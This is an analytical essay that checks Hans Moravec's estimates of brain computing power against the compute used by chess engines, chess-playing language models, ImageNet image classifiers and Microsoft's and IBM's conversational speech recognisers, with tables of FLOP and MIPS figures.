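The share also varies enormously between players. On Moravec's chart of chess machines, a rating of 800 corresponds to a ten-millionth of Deep Blue's search, or about 0.3 MIPS. A beginner with that rating would be using about one part in 300 million of the brain. Kasparov's brain is about the same size as the beginner's, so the difference between them lies entirely in the share, s. The share therefore measures playing strength, expressed as the search a machine needs to match it.

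### Could anyone measure the share?

A useful estimate of the share of the brain's computing power that applies to chess would need evidence other than the performance of chess machines. It would also have to separate two factors that Moravec's "efficiency" combines: how much of the brain works on the game, and how good that tissue is at chess compared with how good the retina is at finding edges.

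Brain imaging can help estimate how much tissue chess uses, but not how efficient that tissue is. A scanner can show which regions become more active when an expert studies a position than when the same person does another task. Suppose it showed that a tenth of the brain was more active. That result would fit a chess budget of 1/30 of the whole-brain figure if the tissue were a third as efficient at chess as the retina is at its own job. It would also fit a budget of 68 MIPS if the tissue were about 1/150,000 as efficient.

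Moravec's own example of arithmetic shows that the amount of brain tissue active in a task reveals little about how much computation the task needs. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) says that tens of billions of neurons "strain" to process one digit per second. Ten billion neurons is a tenth of the brain by his count, so his scaling would give them about 10 million MIPS. He imagined rewiring them as 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations per second, and concluded that they would then outperform a 1-MIPS computer by a factor of a million.

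He had earlier put people's general-purpose calculating ability below a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second, which is under one part in 100 trillion of his whole-brain figure. Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* puts pencil-and-paper arithmetic at about 0.01 operations per second. If arithmetic can fully occupy a brain and still use so little of its power, the plausible range of computing power for chess is far too wide to test Moravec's estimate.

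Counting the positions that strong players examine seems more promising, since chess programs also examine positions. Players who think aloud while choosing a move typically mention tens of positions. If a grandmaster examines 100 positions in three minutes, Moravec's figure of 16,000 instructions per position gives about 9,000 instructions per second, or 0.009 MIPS.

That estimate is surely too low. Stockfish 8 had a rating of only about 1900 when it searched 4,300 positions per move, so a grandmaster must get much more out of each position than Stockfish's scoring rules do. Counting positions is useful only if we also know how much computing goes into each one, and thinking aloud doesn't reveal that.

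Neural networks offer a rough substitute. Monroe and Chalmers' network plays fast chess at grandmaster strength and needs about 26 billion FLOPs to choose a move from a single position. A hundred evaluations in three minutes would take 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 14,000 MIPS, which is 1/7,000 of the 1998 whole-brain figure. The comparison is plausible because *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a language model that reached grandmaster level when combined with search, using a search budget closer to a human player's. But the figure for compute per position still comes from a machine, and a smaller network of the same strength would give a smaller share.

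A whole-brain figure may not be able to set a budget for chess, because that requires knowing what share of the brain's computing goes to chess. Moravec rated people by the smallest computer that could mimic them, so by his measure the computing Kasparov does at chess is the least that any program needs to match him. Measuring the share would therefore require first finding the most efficient chess program, which would already reveal the budget the share was meant to predict.

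A share found for chess wouldn't apply to other games either. In the 1998 peer commentary, Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, noted that chess was relatively simple to program, go much more complex, and everyday thinking more complex still. The same human brain plays both games, so we can infer little about go from an efficiency of 1/30 at chess.

### The older claim that chess is easy

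In a 1991 essay, long before the match, Moravec gave a reason to expect chess to need very little computing power. He argued that survival had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain had become efficient at both. Rational thought, "as in chess", was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the parts of the brain devoted to it were "not well organized". Researchers call the resulting pattern Moravec's paradox: much of what is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse. *Study of the phenomenon of the Moravec's paradox* (Agrawal, 2010) quotes his remark that abstract thought is "not all that intrinsically difficult".

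Later chess programs support Moravec's view that brains are superb at seeing and poor at reasoning, but the estimate that Kasparov used 1/30 of his brain's computing power for chess fits that view badly. Moravec's work suggests that vision takes about a tenth of the brain, so chess at its highest level would take a third as much computing as the whole visual system. By his own earlier reasoning, Moravec should have found 1/30 surprisingly large and suspected that Deep Blue was using much more hardware than it needed.

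The older claim gives a direction but no amount. Moravec comes closest to a number in the same essay, where he says the kinds of rational thought AI had imitated were "only about one millionth of the problem". A millionth of the whole-brain figure is 10 MIPS by the 1988 estimate and 100 MIPS by the 1998 estimate, and Hippke's 68 MIPS falls between them.

Counting this as a hit would be too generous. Moravec used "a million" loosely throughout that essay, and he seems to have used "the problem" to mean the whole task of building an intelligent machine, not the brain's computing power.

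### Enough, but not necessarily needed

The best defence of the whole-brain figure is that the retina argument, if sound, shows only how much computing power is enough. Moravec explained in *ripples and puddles* why the minimum could be much lower.

Moravec's figure assumes a program that imitates the brain at the scale of an edge detector. Imitating each neuron separately would take more computing, but programmers would not need to find efficient algorithms. If they imitated the brain's function in larger pieces, they would have more freedom to find shortcuts and the program would need less computing, though the best programs would be harder to discover. He also thought it possible that a highly abstract program with humanlike intelligence might run on the computers of the time.

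A chess program is an extreme case of building a function from large units instead of imitating neurons. It works directly with squares, pieces and moves. On this reading, champion-level chess at 68 MIPS doesn't contradict Moravec's estimate. It shows how much computation a programmer can save when the whole task has simple, exact rules.

Under this defence, a program that succeeds with little compute can't count as evidence against the figure. The only prediction left is that, for anything a person can do, some program can do it as well on about 10^14 FLOP/s, or at most 10^15 after allowing for what we know about the retina.

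That prediction could be wrong, but it would be hard to disprove because, as McCarthy would have pointed out, such a program may still exist even if nobody has found it. Evidence against the figure would have to build up over time. It would be more reasonable to doubt the figure than to keep waiting for a better program if researchers had had machines well above 10^15 FLOP/s for years and had learned to match people at some task, but their most efficient system still needed a hundred times the bound despite serious efforts to shrink it.

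Chess was unlikely to produce such a failure. The rating trend available in 1990 implied that a machine would need only 110,000 to 250,000 MIPS to match Kasparov, less than 1/400 of the 1998 whole-brain figure. Extending that trend was enough to predict a win well below the ceiling, without using the retina argument.

### Language models that play chess

A chess program can only play chess, so it is a poor comparison for Kasparov. A general-purpose language model is a closer one because, like a person, it plays an unfamiliar game using a system shaped by other tasks. Its computing power can also be estimated, unlike a brain's.

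*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models. On each turn, a model could request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. Most models couldn't reliably beat an opponent that chose its moves at random. Models trained to reason in writing before they answer won 45% of these games on average, while the others won less than 1%.

The team then played the better models against Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. OpenAI's o3 did best, at its low reasoning setting, with a rating of 758 on Chess.com's scale. The site's average player is rated 611, and its top-rated player, Magnus Carlsen, is rated 2839.

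A language model does about two FLOPs per active weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes. Multiplying this by the number of tokens per move gives the compute it uses per move. OpenAI hasn't published the size of o3, so the table's figure of 100 billion active weights is an assumption. The second-to-last column spreads the compute over three minutes, as for the chess machines.

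| System | Tokens per move | Active weights | FLOPs per move | FLOP/s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (low) | 1,927 | 100 billion (assumed) | 4 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^12 | Rated 758 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4,585 | 37 billion | 3 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^12 | Scored 32% against random moves |
| QwQ-32B | 8,158 | 32 billion | 5 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^12 | Lost all 30 games against random moves |
| Deep Blue | – | – | 6 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^12 | Beat Kasparov |

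QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, used almost as much computation per move as Deep Blue but couldn't finish a game. A general system's total computing power is evidently a very poor guide to how well it plays chess.

These numbers also give a rough estimate of o3's efficiency at chess. On Moravec's chart, a dedicated machine needs about 0.3 MIPS for a rating of 800, while o3 used about 2 million MIPS to play at a similar level, so its efficiency was about one in seven million. The rating scales differ and the size of o3 is a guess, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but it is still far below 1/30. A champion who has studied chess since childhood must be far more efficient than a model with little training in it, but the comparison gives no reason to expect 1/30 in particular.

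Some of the models' weakness has little to do with chess. QwQ-32B lost all its games by giving invalid responses or running out of turns. When Kolasani and colleagues supplied the board and legal moves directly, o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, improved its score against a random-move opponent from 73% to 97%. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 32% to 63% when other models helped turn its ideas into valid moves.

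The rating of 758 is also uncertain. The o3 model scored 82% against Dragon's weakest level, which implies a rating of about 510, and 72% against a level rated 500 points higher, which implies about 910. The team counted a failure to answer in time as a loss, which may explain some of the defeats by weak opponents.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on chess brought a model with only 8 billion weights close to the level of much larger reasoning models. The training improved the model's play without increasing the compute needed to run it, much as practice does for a human player.

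Models improved in 2026, but it is hard to say by how much. In April, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first among 265 models on a chess leaderboard, with a rating of 1869. Another ranking, from July, gave the same model 1149. The 720-point gap shows how much these ratings depend on the opponents and the rules. Both ratings are well below grandmaster level, though newer models may be stronger. Google hasn't published Gemini's size, so its compute per move is unknown.

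The whole-brain figure still holds as an upper limit on the compute needed for chess. If o3 is the assumed size, it played like an ordinary amateur using about 1/50 of the 1998 whole-brain figure. Even if a general-purpose model needed more than 10^15 FLOP/s to play like Kasparov, a small chess program would still play as well with far less compute.

### Where the scaling has a basis

In the 1991 essay, Moravec limited his brain estimate to operations that the nervous system does "extremely efficiently and well", and gave arithmetic as the opposite extreme. That condition rules out a task budget for chess. By the same condition, a budget makes sense when a known part of the brain is largely devoted to the task and evolution has had long enough to make that part about as efficient as the retina. The task's share of the whole-brain figure is then that part's share of brain tissue, which anatomists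 can measure without looking at any machine.

Moravec's retina-based estimate fits vision best, because vision is ancient, occupies about a tenth of the brain and begins in the retina. It fits hearing nearly as well, except that understanding speech also requires knowledge of language. Language is a harder case because it is far younger than vision and nobody can identify the boundaries of the brain tissue it uses. People do use language with little effort, though, which suggests that the brain handles it well.

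Even for vision, the method gives only an upper bound on the compute needed, because a programmer may find shortcuts that evolution missed. This bound is lower than the one for the whole brain, so it is easier to disprove. If the most efficient programs that see as well as people needed 10^14 FLOP/s, the whole-brain bound would still hold, but the idea that each part of the brain computes in proportion to its size would be doubtful.

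## Did image recognition reach human level at the estimated compute?

Moravec had published his estimate of 1,000,000 MIPS for the human visual system by 1996. In 2015, a neural network first passed the usual human score for naming the objects in photographs. It used perhaps 60 times Moravec's estimate, mostly to remove the last few errors, but a later network does about as well with a fiftieth of his estimate or less. Naming objects is only a small part of seeing, and nobody has shown how much computing power the rest takes.

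### How people scored on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs that online workers sorted into more than 20,000 categories. An annual contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 categories. Every team trained its program on the same set of about 1.2 million pictures, then tested it on 100,000 others whose labels the organisers kept secret. A picture may show several objects but has only one official label, so a program could name five categories and was counted right if they included that label. Its top-5 error is the share of test pictures it got wrong. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error as 28.2% in 2010, 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired this part of the contest.

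The human score comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), in which the organisers tested two people. Each saw a test picture beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures per category, and chose five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know which categories existed, so both practised first. One practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 with an error rate of 5.1%. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%.

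"Human level" on ImageNet usually means an error rate of 5.1%, which is one person's score. That person was probably the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who writes on his website that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet" and that he had to learn a lot about dog breeds for the task.

The first person's score amounts to about 76 mistakes in 1,500 pictures. On a different random sample of the same size, he could easily have had an error of anywhere from 4% to 6.2%, so a network with an error of 4.94% is level with him. The choice of person matters more than the choice of pictures. If the second person had set the standard, machines would have reached human level in 2013, when the best entry trained only on the contest's pictures had an error of 11.7%. Of the 204 pictures that both people labelled, they both got only five wrong, or 2.4%. A small team of people might therefore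 have stayed ahead of the machines until about 2017, though five pictures is a small basis for that estimate.

Many of the first person's mistakes had little to do with eyesight. In 37% of them he confused similar kinds of animal, such as dog breeds, of which the contest has more than 120. In another 24% he overlooked the right category. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same pictures. About a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, which caused none of the human errors, and 13% involved photographs with colour filters. A network can therefore beat this person by classifying more breeds correctly, even if its vision is worse.

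### The networks of 2015

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported the first error below 5.1%. They reached 4.94% in February 2015 with networks whose units pass positive signals on unchanged and shrink negative ones by a learned factor. The same Microsoft team won that year's contest with an error of 3.57%. Their new design, the residual network or ResNet, has groups of layers that each learn only a correction to their input, which makes very deep networks trainable. (*Introduction to Computer Vision* calls ResNet the first to beat people, but the earlier networks had done so ten months before.)

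The simplest comparison with Moravec uses ResNet-152, the version with 152 layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, give its cost as 11.3 billion multiply-adds for one picture of 224 × 224 pixels. A multiply-add is one multiplication and one addition, so it counts as two FLOPs. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) confirms the conversion with a smaller network, ResNet-18. Counting two FLOPs per multiply-add, it reports 3.6 billion, twice the 1.8 billion that He and colleagues give. The calculation for ResNet-152 is then:

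11.3 × 10^9 multiply-adds × 2 × 10 pictures per second = 2.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s

That is about 230,000 MIPS, roughly a quarter of Moravec's figure and well within a factor of ten.

But a single pass through ResNet-152 probably doesn't reach human level. Its error was still 5.71% when the team averaged its answers over ten crops of each picture, and fell to 4.49% only when they averaged over five picture sizes. The compute such a network needs grows roughly in proportion to the picture's area, and the five sizes together have at least 18 times the area of one small crop. Processing all five sizes at ten pictures per second takes about 4 million MIPS, or 8 million if the team also averaged in mirror images, as they had in their earlier work.

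The February 2015 system, which combined six networks, used even more compute. The largest network needs 53 billion multiply-adds per pass, and the other designs the team describes need 19 to 23 billion. If the other five networks were all that size, the six together would need about 160 billion, or 3 million MIPS at ten pictures per second with one small crop per picture. But the team tested at several sizes and with mirror images. The three sizes they list for one network would make the work about 18 times as large, bringing the compute for the first success to nearly 60 million MIPS.

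Most of this computing reduced the error only slightly. The best single network had an error of 7.38% with ten crops and 5.71% with several sizes, and combining six networks lowered it to 4.94%. The extra computing was worthwhile in a contest decided by fractions of a percent, but it is a poor guide to how much computing the task needs.

### The smallest network that does as well

Carlsmith noted that EfficientNet-B2, a network designed to save computation, has a top-5 error of about 5% and needs 10^9 FLOPs per picture. If that figure is in multiply-adds, as such figures often are, the total is 2 × 10^9 FLOPs. At ten pictures per second, it needs 10,000 to 20,000 MIPS.

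Networks that use much less compute seem to be less accurate. According to *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (2026), MobileNetV3-Large, a network for phones, needs 219 million multiply-adds per picture, or 4,400 MIPS at ten pictures per second. Its first guess is right for 75.2% of pictures, compared with 78.6% for ResNet-152 with ten crops. Older networks with about the same first-guess accuracy have a top-5 error of around 7.6%, so MobileNetV3-Large would fall short of the person who practised on 500 pictures but comfortably beat the one who practised on 100.

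| System | Top-5 error | FLOPs per picture | MIPS at ten pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six networks, February 2015, several sizes | 4.94% | About 6 × 10^12 | About 60 million |
| ResNet-152, five sizes | 4.49% | 4 × 10^11 to 8 × 10^11 | 4 million to 8 million |
| ResNet-152, ten crops | 5.71% | 2.3 × 10^11 | 2.3 million |
| ResNet-152, one pass | Probably above 5.71% | 2.3 × 10^10 | 230,000 |
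| EfficientNet-B2 | About 5% | 10^9 to 2 × 10^9 | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | About 7.6% (inferred) | 4.4 × 10^8 | 4,400 |

A network with few weights can still need a lot of computation. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* describes networks modelled on the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system. The larger one has a third as many weights as ResNet-18 but needs four times as much computation, and it is slightly less accurate. This is only one design, but the result fits Moravec's expectation that a program can use shortcuts if it doesn't have to copy the biology.

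For image classification, Moravec's estimate of 1,000,000 MIPS is a near miss in both directions. The first system to reach human level used about 60 times more compute, and EfficientNet-B2, which uses the least of any known system that does, needs 50 to 100 times less. ResNet-152 falls between them and counts as a hit. The first system's higher compute doesn't show that the estimate was too low, since EfficientNet-B2 needs far less than 1,000,000 MIPS. EfficientNet-B2's result doesn't refute the estimate either, because Moravec's figure covers everything the visual system does. If vision instead gets a tenth of the corrected whole-brain range of 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, it would have 1 million to 100 million MIPS, and EfficientNet-B2 uses between a fiftieth and a ten-thousandth of that.

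### Ten pictures per second or one per minute?

All these figures assume ten pictures per second, but the two people in the ImageNet test averaged about one per minute. Using the human pace would reduce the required compute 600-fold. EfficientNet-B2 would then need only 17 to 33 MIPS, and ResNet-152 run at five image sizes would need no more than about 14,000 MIPS.

One picture per minute is a misleading rate for sight, because people recognised some pictures quickly and spent several minutes on others, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog or monkey. But ten per second is also doubtful, since nobody has shown that a person can achieve a 5.1% error rate at that speed.

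A timed test avoids this problem. Carlsmith cited a 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues in which people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. The networks were more than five percentage points more accurate than people on ordinary pictures, but people generally did better on pictures the experimenters had altered. The networks therefore probably count as human-level at roughly the faster rate for clear photographs seen at a glance, but not for distorted ones.

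### Wrong labels and unfamiliar pictures

The official labels are unreliable. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), five people judged each label proposed for the 50,000 validation pictures. The study kept 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures and dropped the other 3,163 pictures because no label was good enough. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that in nearly a third of the pictures with several objects, the official label wasn't the object people considered the main one. Allowing five guesses makes up for most of this confusion, but it also overstates the accuracy of programs on pictures with a single object, where four of the guesses can be plainly wrong.

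Flawed labels account for some, but not all, of the machines' measured errors. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites work concluding that the original labels underestimate machine accuracy. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a study of the mistakes models still made. Nearly half were valid alternative labels, but even for the most advanced models, about 40% were errors that human reviewers could easily spot. Because the labels are so noisy, a difference of a few tenths of a percent between a person and a network means little.

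Carlsmith reported that networks did 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove the regularities that help networks on ordinary datasets. A larger network, BiT-L, later raised the best top-5 accuracy on ObjectNet to 80%. Carlsmith estimated that BiT-L uses about 100 times as much compute as EfficientNet-B2, so it would need 1 million to 2 million MIPS to process ten pictures per second. That is very close to Moravec's figure, but the match is a coincidence of one network's size, and BiT-L still gets a fifth of the pictures wrong when allowed five guesses for each.

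### What classification leaves out

The *Rectifiers* paper warned that its result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general. Machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects that people recognize easily. A classifier also handles one small, still picture at a time. Human vision follows motion, judges depth, chooses where to look next, covers a wide field and keeps a stable picture of the room while the eyes jump.

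Adjusting for some of these differences brings the compute closer to Moravec's figure. He assumed images of a million pixels, 20 times as many as in a 224 × 224 image. If compute scales with the number of pixels, EfficientNet-B2 would need 200,000 to 400,000 MIPS on such images. This adjustment may be too large, because the eye sees sharply only near the centre of its field of view.

Finding objects takes more computation than naming them. EfficientDet-D7, a network that marks where each object in a picture is, uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOPs per picture, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2 by Carlsmith's count. At ten pictures per second, that is 3 million MIPS, or 6 million if the figure counts multiply-adds. Carlsmith was less confident about comparing such networks with people, so this is only a rough guide to how much computation a fuller kind of vision needs with the methods of 2020.

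Recent tests have found that vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, do much worse than people on some visual tasks. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 questions that need very little language, such as tracing a line through a tangle or finding two identical shapes. They drew on children's textbooks and standard tests of visual development to choose the kinds of task, then gathered similar pictures from the internet and had annotators write the questions. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and in a smaller trial it was about 20% behind six-year-olds. It did worst at following lines and imagining solid objects. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that no model scored more than 20.5% at counting blocks in a three-dimensional stack, a task people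 did perfectly.

Two other tests found similar results. *KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with children aged six and seven on ten kinds of simple visual task, and the models did substantially worse. In *VisRes Bench* (2025), models scored around 50% at completing missing parts of natural images, which an average person does easily. Extra training on the task improved their scores, but they were still far below people's.

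These January scores are too old to show what machines can see now, because models improved so much during 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a newer model that scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and beat the human standard for efficient play on 96% of the levels. Those games mostly test reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the gap in basic vision has closed.

The failures also don't show that vision needs more computing than Moravec thought. At two FLOPs per weight per token, a model with 20 billion active weights that writes 5,000 tokens before it answers uses 2 × 10^14 FLOPs. A visual system running at 1,000,000 MIPS would need more than three minutes to do that much computing. A child probably needs less time than that to follow a line through a tangle. *KidVis* also found that adding weights didn't steadily improve basic perception. These models probably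 lacked the right training or design.

Vision as a whole therefore gets no score. The figure of 1,000,000 MIPS has not been disproved yet, but only because no one has a system that clearly sees as well as a person and runs on a known amount of compute. Such a system would test Moravec's estimate much better than any classifier could, particularly if engineers later tried hard to reduce the compute it needed.

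### Working backwards from the networks to the brain

Two writers reversed the comparison and used image networks to estimate the compute of the whole brain. Both divided a network's compute by the share of the brain they assumed does the same job, so a smaller share gives a higher estimate.

Carlsmith started with EfficientNet-B2 at 10^10 FLOP/s. He then raised this to account for abilities the network lacks, multiplying by 10 for the eye's higher resolution, 100 for recognition as robust as BiT-L's, or 1,000 for further improvements. He admitted that the factor of 1,000 was more or less arbitrary. To estimate the share of the brain used for classification, he put the visual cortex at 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons and assumed that 10% or 1% of its capacity goes into the task. His lowest estimate was 1% of V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes.

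The other estimate comes from *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. It uses CoAtNet-7, one of the most accurate networks of its time, which needs 2.6 × 10^12 FLOPs per picture, or 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s at ten pictures per second. The post matches the network to V1 alone, which has 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and multiplies by the ratio, about 307, to get 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

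The table shows how much depends on the share. The last four rows vary the LessWrong calculation.

| Estimate | Compute for recognition (FLOP/s) | Share of the brain | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10^11 | 0.1 to 1% | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Carlsmith, middle | 10^12 | 0.01 to 0.1% | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| Carlsmith, high | 10^13 | 0.003 to 0.03% | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| LessWrong, V1 by neurons | 2.6 × 10^13 | 0.3% | 8 × 10^15 |
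| CoAtNet-7, V1 by volume | 2.6 × 10^13 | 1% | 2.6 × 10^15 |
| CoAtNet-7, Moravec's tenth for vision | 2.6 × 10^13 | 10% | 2.6 × 10^14 |
| EfficientNet-B2, V1 by neurons | 10^10 | 0.3% | 3 × 10^12 |
| EfficientNet-B2, Moravec's tenth for vision | 10^10 | 10% | 10^11 |

Matching a whole network to V1 seems wrong. Carlsmith described experiments in which networks trained to classify images predicted about half of the explainable activity of neurons in monkeys' V1, and about half in the inferior temporal cortex, a much later stage of visual processing. If different layers of a network resemble different stages, the natural match is the chain of areas that runs from V1 to object recognition. Both writers chose small shares to be cautious, since overstating what a network does would make their estimates of the brain's compute too low. But this caution pushes the estimates upward, with no limit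 on how far.

The share may not have a true value. Neurons in V1 also carry signals about an animal's movements and position, so there is no separate block of tissue for naming objects. Carlsmith compared the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He took his results only as weak evidence that his main range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, isn't far too low.

The LessWrong author was similarly doubtful. After collecting the numbers, he realised that V1 does much more than recognise still pictures of 512 × 512 pixels, and concluded that his starting assumption didn't hold. He had also picked a network that needs 2,600 times as much compute as EfficientNet-B2, although EfficientNet-B2 also matches the human score. The choice of network affects his answer more than the choice between V1 and the whole visual system does. Depending on these two choices, the method can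 give anything from 10^11 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That range is so wide that finding Moravec's 10^14 within it is little evidence for his estimate.

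## Did speech recognition reach human level at the estimated compute?

Speech recognition seems to have reached human level on telephone conversations with compute close to the earlier estimate of about 1 million MIPS. Microsoft's 2016 system, the first to match professional transcribers on such conversations, probably needed between 1 million and 12 million MIPS to keep up with a speaker. In 2015, a much smaller network had matched people on speech read aloud, using about 7,000 MIPS.

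### Sphinx II and the speech budget

Moravec presented Sphinx II, which ran on 115 MIPS in total, as an example of a wider pattern. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were carefully written by hand. By 100 MIPS, programs had so many adjustable settings that automatic learning could set them better than people could. Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon trained Sphinx II this way, on hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers.

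The speech budget rests on a guess that hearing takes 1% of the brain, and other writers have had to guess this share too. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the engineer Eric Drexler wrote that the cortex relevant to hearing and understanding speech is probably more than 1% of the brain. He said that closer study of the literature could refine his estimates of cortical volume.

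The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a smaller share in an estimate that Carlsmith listed without checking. Kurzweil started from software that imitates parts of the human auditory system. The software needed 10^11 calculations per second to locate sounds, and he assigned that job 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. This matches Moravec's figure, but the match depends on the 0.1%.

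Locating sounds is only part of hearing, so 0.1% is probably too low for speech. Taking 0.1% to 3% of the 1998 whole-brain figure gives 100,000 to 3 million MIPS. The later corrections to the retina estimate widen this range by a factor of ten in each direction.

### The claims of human parity

Microsoft and IBM both tested their systems on a set of English telephone calls from 2000. In the Switchboard part, strangers discuss an assigned topic, while in the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Each part has about 21,000 words. The word error rate is the number of words a transcriber gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript.

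Researchers had long quoted 4% as the human error rate on such calls. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced this number to a "personal communication" and measured the rate themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription company every week, so one week they added the test calls without comment. One transcriber wrote a draft of each call and a second corrected it. The transcribers' error rates were slightly higher than those of Microsoft's system on both parts of the test.

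IBM disputed the result. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three transcribers from the company Appen work on the same calls and a senior colleague check their work. IBM and Appen chose people with good records on past projects. The transcribers listened to each recording three or four times and took 12 to 14 times its length to write a first draft.

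| Transcriber | Switchboard error | CallHome error |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Professionals, measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Appen's three transcribers, first drafts | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
| Appen's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| Microsoft's system, August 2017 | 5.1% | Not reported |

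On Switchboard the disagreement is small. Microsoft's 2016 system made about 21 fewer errors than its transcribers in 21,000 words, which is a tie. IBM's system made fewer errors than two of Appen's three first-draft transcripts, but more than the best one. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, August 2017) reported a 5.1% error rate, the same as the best of Appen's transcribers after checking. It concluded that human accuracy is a range that depends on how hard people try.

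The disagreement matters much more on CallHome, where even the worst of Appen's first drafts was clearly better than either company's system. Much of the difference between the two human measurements comes from omitted words. Microsoft's transcribers omitted "I" 73 times, while Appen's best transcriber omitted it 20 times. Xiong and colleagues had suggested that people under pressure to work fast might leave out words they were unsure of. Appen's transcribers also had the rest of the conversation for context, while Microsoft's heard isolated fragments.

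Saon and colleagues also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the training data, so the networks had already learned from their voices. They considered the IBM system's average word error rate across six sets of test calls, about 8%, more realistic than its 5.5% on Switchboard.

Both measurements seem sound. Microsoft measured the human accuracy a paying customer would normally get, while IBM measured the accuracy good transcribers can reach with time and care. By the standard used here, Microsoft's 2016 system reached human level, but it didn't match a careful expert at transcribing casual conversation.

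People and machines also made similar types of error, mostly on short words like "and" and "it". The main exception was that Microsoft's system often confused "uh", a sign that the speaker has more to say, with "uh-huh", a cue for the other person to go on. In a small test reported in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017), people found it difficult to tell human transcripts from machine ones.

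### How much compute did the Microsoft system use?

Xiong and colleagues published running times but not operation counts, so the compute has to be estimated. Their system used acoustic networks that examined the sound 100 times per second and estimated which speech sound was present. A search program turned these estimates into 500 candidate transcripts for each stretch of speech, and language models scored how plausible each candidate was as English. The system combined the results from all the acoustic networks by a weighted vote.

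1. **Acoustic networks.** The team chose from nine: three ResNets, one network called LACE, one called VGG, and four recurrent networks that read the recording in both directions. On an Nvidia Titan X graphics card, a ResNet took 0.15 seconds per second of speech, LACE took 0.081 and a recurrent network 0.0081. If VGG, which they didn't time, was as slow as a ResNet, all nine took 0.71 seconds. The card's peak speed was about 6.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so the networks needed at most 4.8 × 10^12.
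2. **Search.** This took a 12-core processor a little over a second per second of speech for each network. Even with every core busy, nine searches come to only about 10^12 instructions per second.
3. **Language models.** The final system used four neural language models with about 62 million weights each, or 124 million FLOPs per word. The calls contain 2.8 words per second, so scoring 500 candidates takes 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP/s per model. Four models working on the output of nine acoustic networks need about 6 × 10^12.

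The total is about 12 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 12 million MIPS, but the true figure is probably lower because graphics cards rarely run at peak speed. A direct count of the weights in one of the recurrent networks gives 8.7 × 10^9 FLOP/s, a sixth of the estimate based on its running time. The 500 candidates also share most of their words, so a careful program could avoid much of the rescoring. If the final system used only one ResNet, the card ran at 45% of its peak and the other two stages needed little compute, the total would be about 1 million MIPS.

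Microsoft's 2017 system used about the same compute for acoustic modeling but had 14 neural language models. By the same method, it needed between 2 million and 20 million MIPS.

Much of this compute removed only the last few errors, as with the first image networks to reach human level. With only the four recurrent networks and the language models, the system had error rates of 6.0% on Switchboard and 11.6% on CallHome, almost matching Microsoft's transcribers. Judging by their number of weights, the four networks needed only about 42,000 MIPS, though rescoring their candidate transcripts could still have taken up to 3 million MIPS.

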